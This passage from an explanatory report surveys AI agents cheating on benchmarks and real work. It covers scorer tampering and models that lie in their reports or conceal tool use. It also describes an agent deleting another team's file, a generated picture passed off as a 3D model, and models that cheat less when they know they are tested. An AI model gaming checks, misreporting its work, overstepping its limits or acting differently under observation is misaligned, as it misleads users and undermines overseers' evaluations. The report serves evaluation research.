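According to Faisal, three kinds of behaviour counted as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a store of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. *ImpossibleBench* covers only tests that agents pass, so it would not count this as cheating, and the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

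| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

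An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario. The first model would be much worse for a user whose work resembled that one scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which are more useful than the overall ranking for seeing where a model cheats.

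Gray Swan keeps the test items private so developers can't train models on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Users report cheating in everyday work too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat, because users rarely post about successful runs and can't report cheating they didn't notice.

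### A room that existed only as a picture

Agents can cheat very convincingly on a visual check. In the Remote Labor Index, run by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, agents do real freelance projects and people judge whether a client would accept the results. One project called for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture and a 3D model of the room. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the picture came from an image generator, while the 3D model itself was crude and misshapen, with no surface textures.

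In the notation of the visual feedback loop, the picture *v* should have been *R*(*c*), the result of displaying the agent's own work *c*. GPT-5.5 supplied a *v* that did not come from *c*, much as the Space Jam agent used the target screenshot as its background. Space Jam visitors would still see the page they expected, but a client who wanted to move the bath or have a builder work from the 3D model would find that the model did not contain the attractive room in the picture.

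Somebody has to open the 3D file and look at its geometry to find this, because comparing the picture with the brief wouldn't reveal it. That is difficult for an automated judge that can't reliably use the software. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models' work. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, people rejected about two thirds of the projects it accepted.

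Most of that error could come from agents wrongly believing their work is done, rather than from cheating. The same account describes them as overly optimistic about their own work. It also describes a separate critic that inspected each project and sent it back for revision until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out, yet the bathroom picture still reached the human judges.

### What the agent takes the test to be

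Some apparent cheating depends on how the instructions are worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was taking a test of "your ability" at chess. In all 20 games, Astra used a chess program available on the computer, and it never disclosed this in its final report. Hoang then added a definition saying that the test concerned the model's own reasoning, and Astra did not use the program in any of the next five games.

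A model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, so the 20 games are weak evidence of deliberate cheating. But the agent's failure to mention the program would mislead the user whether or not it meant to cheat. The definition may also have worked partly by alerting the model to what the experimenter was looking for.

That possibility matters because some newer models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark for measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

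Across peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Almost all of Fable's cheating came from two environments. In some of those runs, peralice first suspected that the graders were wrong, because Fable's description of its solution sounded honest. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the description didn't match those in the code.

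peralice also found Fable 5.2 exploiting a weak scorer on a normal programming task, and suggests that Fable's advantage over Opus 5.5 is mostly limited to recognisable traps. peralice calls these results, which come from a few days' work, very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating score in a test designed to tempt agents could overstate how honestly a model behaves elsewhere. Gray Swan's tests, in which Fable and Opus have the same score, may not show the same effect.

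### A model that OpenAI did not release

Such behaviour now affects which models companies release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's internal tests of the model. The model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, and these faults are more serious in such a model because nobody may be watching when they occur.

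The press accounts describe the kinds of behaviour but give no rates, so they don't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra cheated more than the models other companies were selling. The decision shows that OpenAI considered the problem bad enough to give up a product launch. Less than two months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table.

### Whether training can remove cheating

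One interpretation of these results is that cheating is inherent in optimising a score, because any score leaves something out and a capable agent searching for a high score will sometimes find a way to get it without doing the work. Agents cheated more when they had several submissions, which fits this interpretation. Faisal also describes evidence from Anthropic that fits it: models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

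The other interpretation is based on the large gaps between models. In the same scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Optimisation may push agents towards cheating, but it evidently doesn't determine how often they cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, as one would expect if developers were learning to train models not to cheat.

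Differences in ability complicate this comparison. A model that can do more of the tasks honestly has a higher *h*, so it would cheat less often even if its tendency to cheat, *k*, were unchanged. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found a similar pattern within individual models, some of which almost never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more on harder versions. Thaman concludes that training appears to suppress cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution.

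Changing the environment may prevent cheating more reliably than training does. In the same experiments, simple protections lowered the cheating rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks that the models completed. However, developers have to anticipate the shortcuts, and the protections don't change an agent's behaviour in environments that lack them.

The evidence supports a limited version of the second reading. Training can probably reduce cheating a great deal on familiar kinds of task, but nobody has shown that the improvement lasts when honest work keeps failing. Running the latest models on impossible tasks, where *h* is always zero, would be a good way to find out. The researchers would also have to make the contradictions hard to recognise as a test, because models might cheat less when they know they are being tested.
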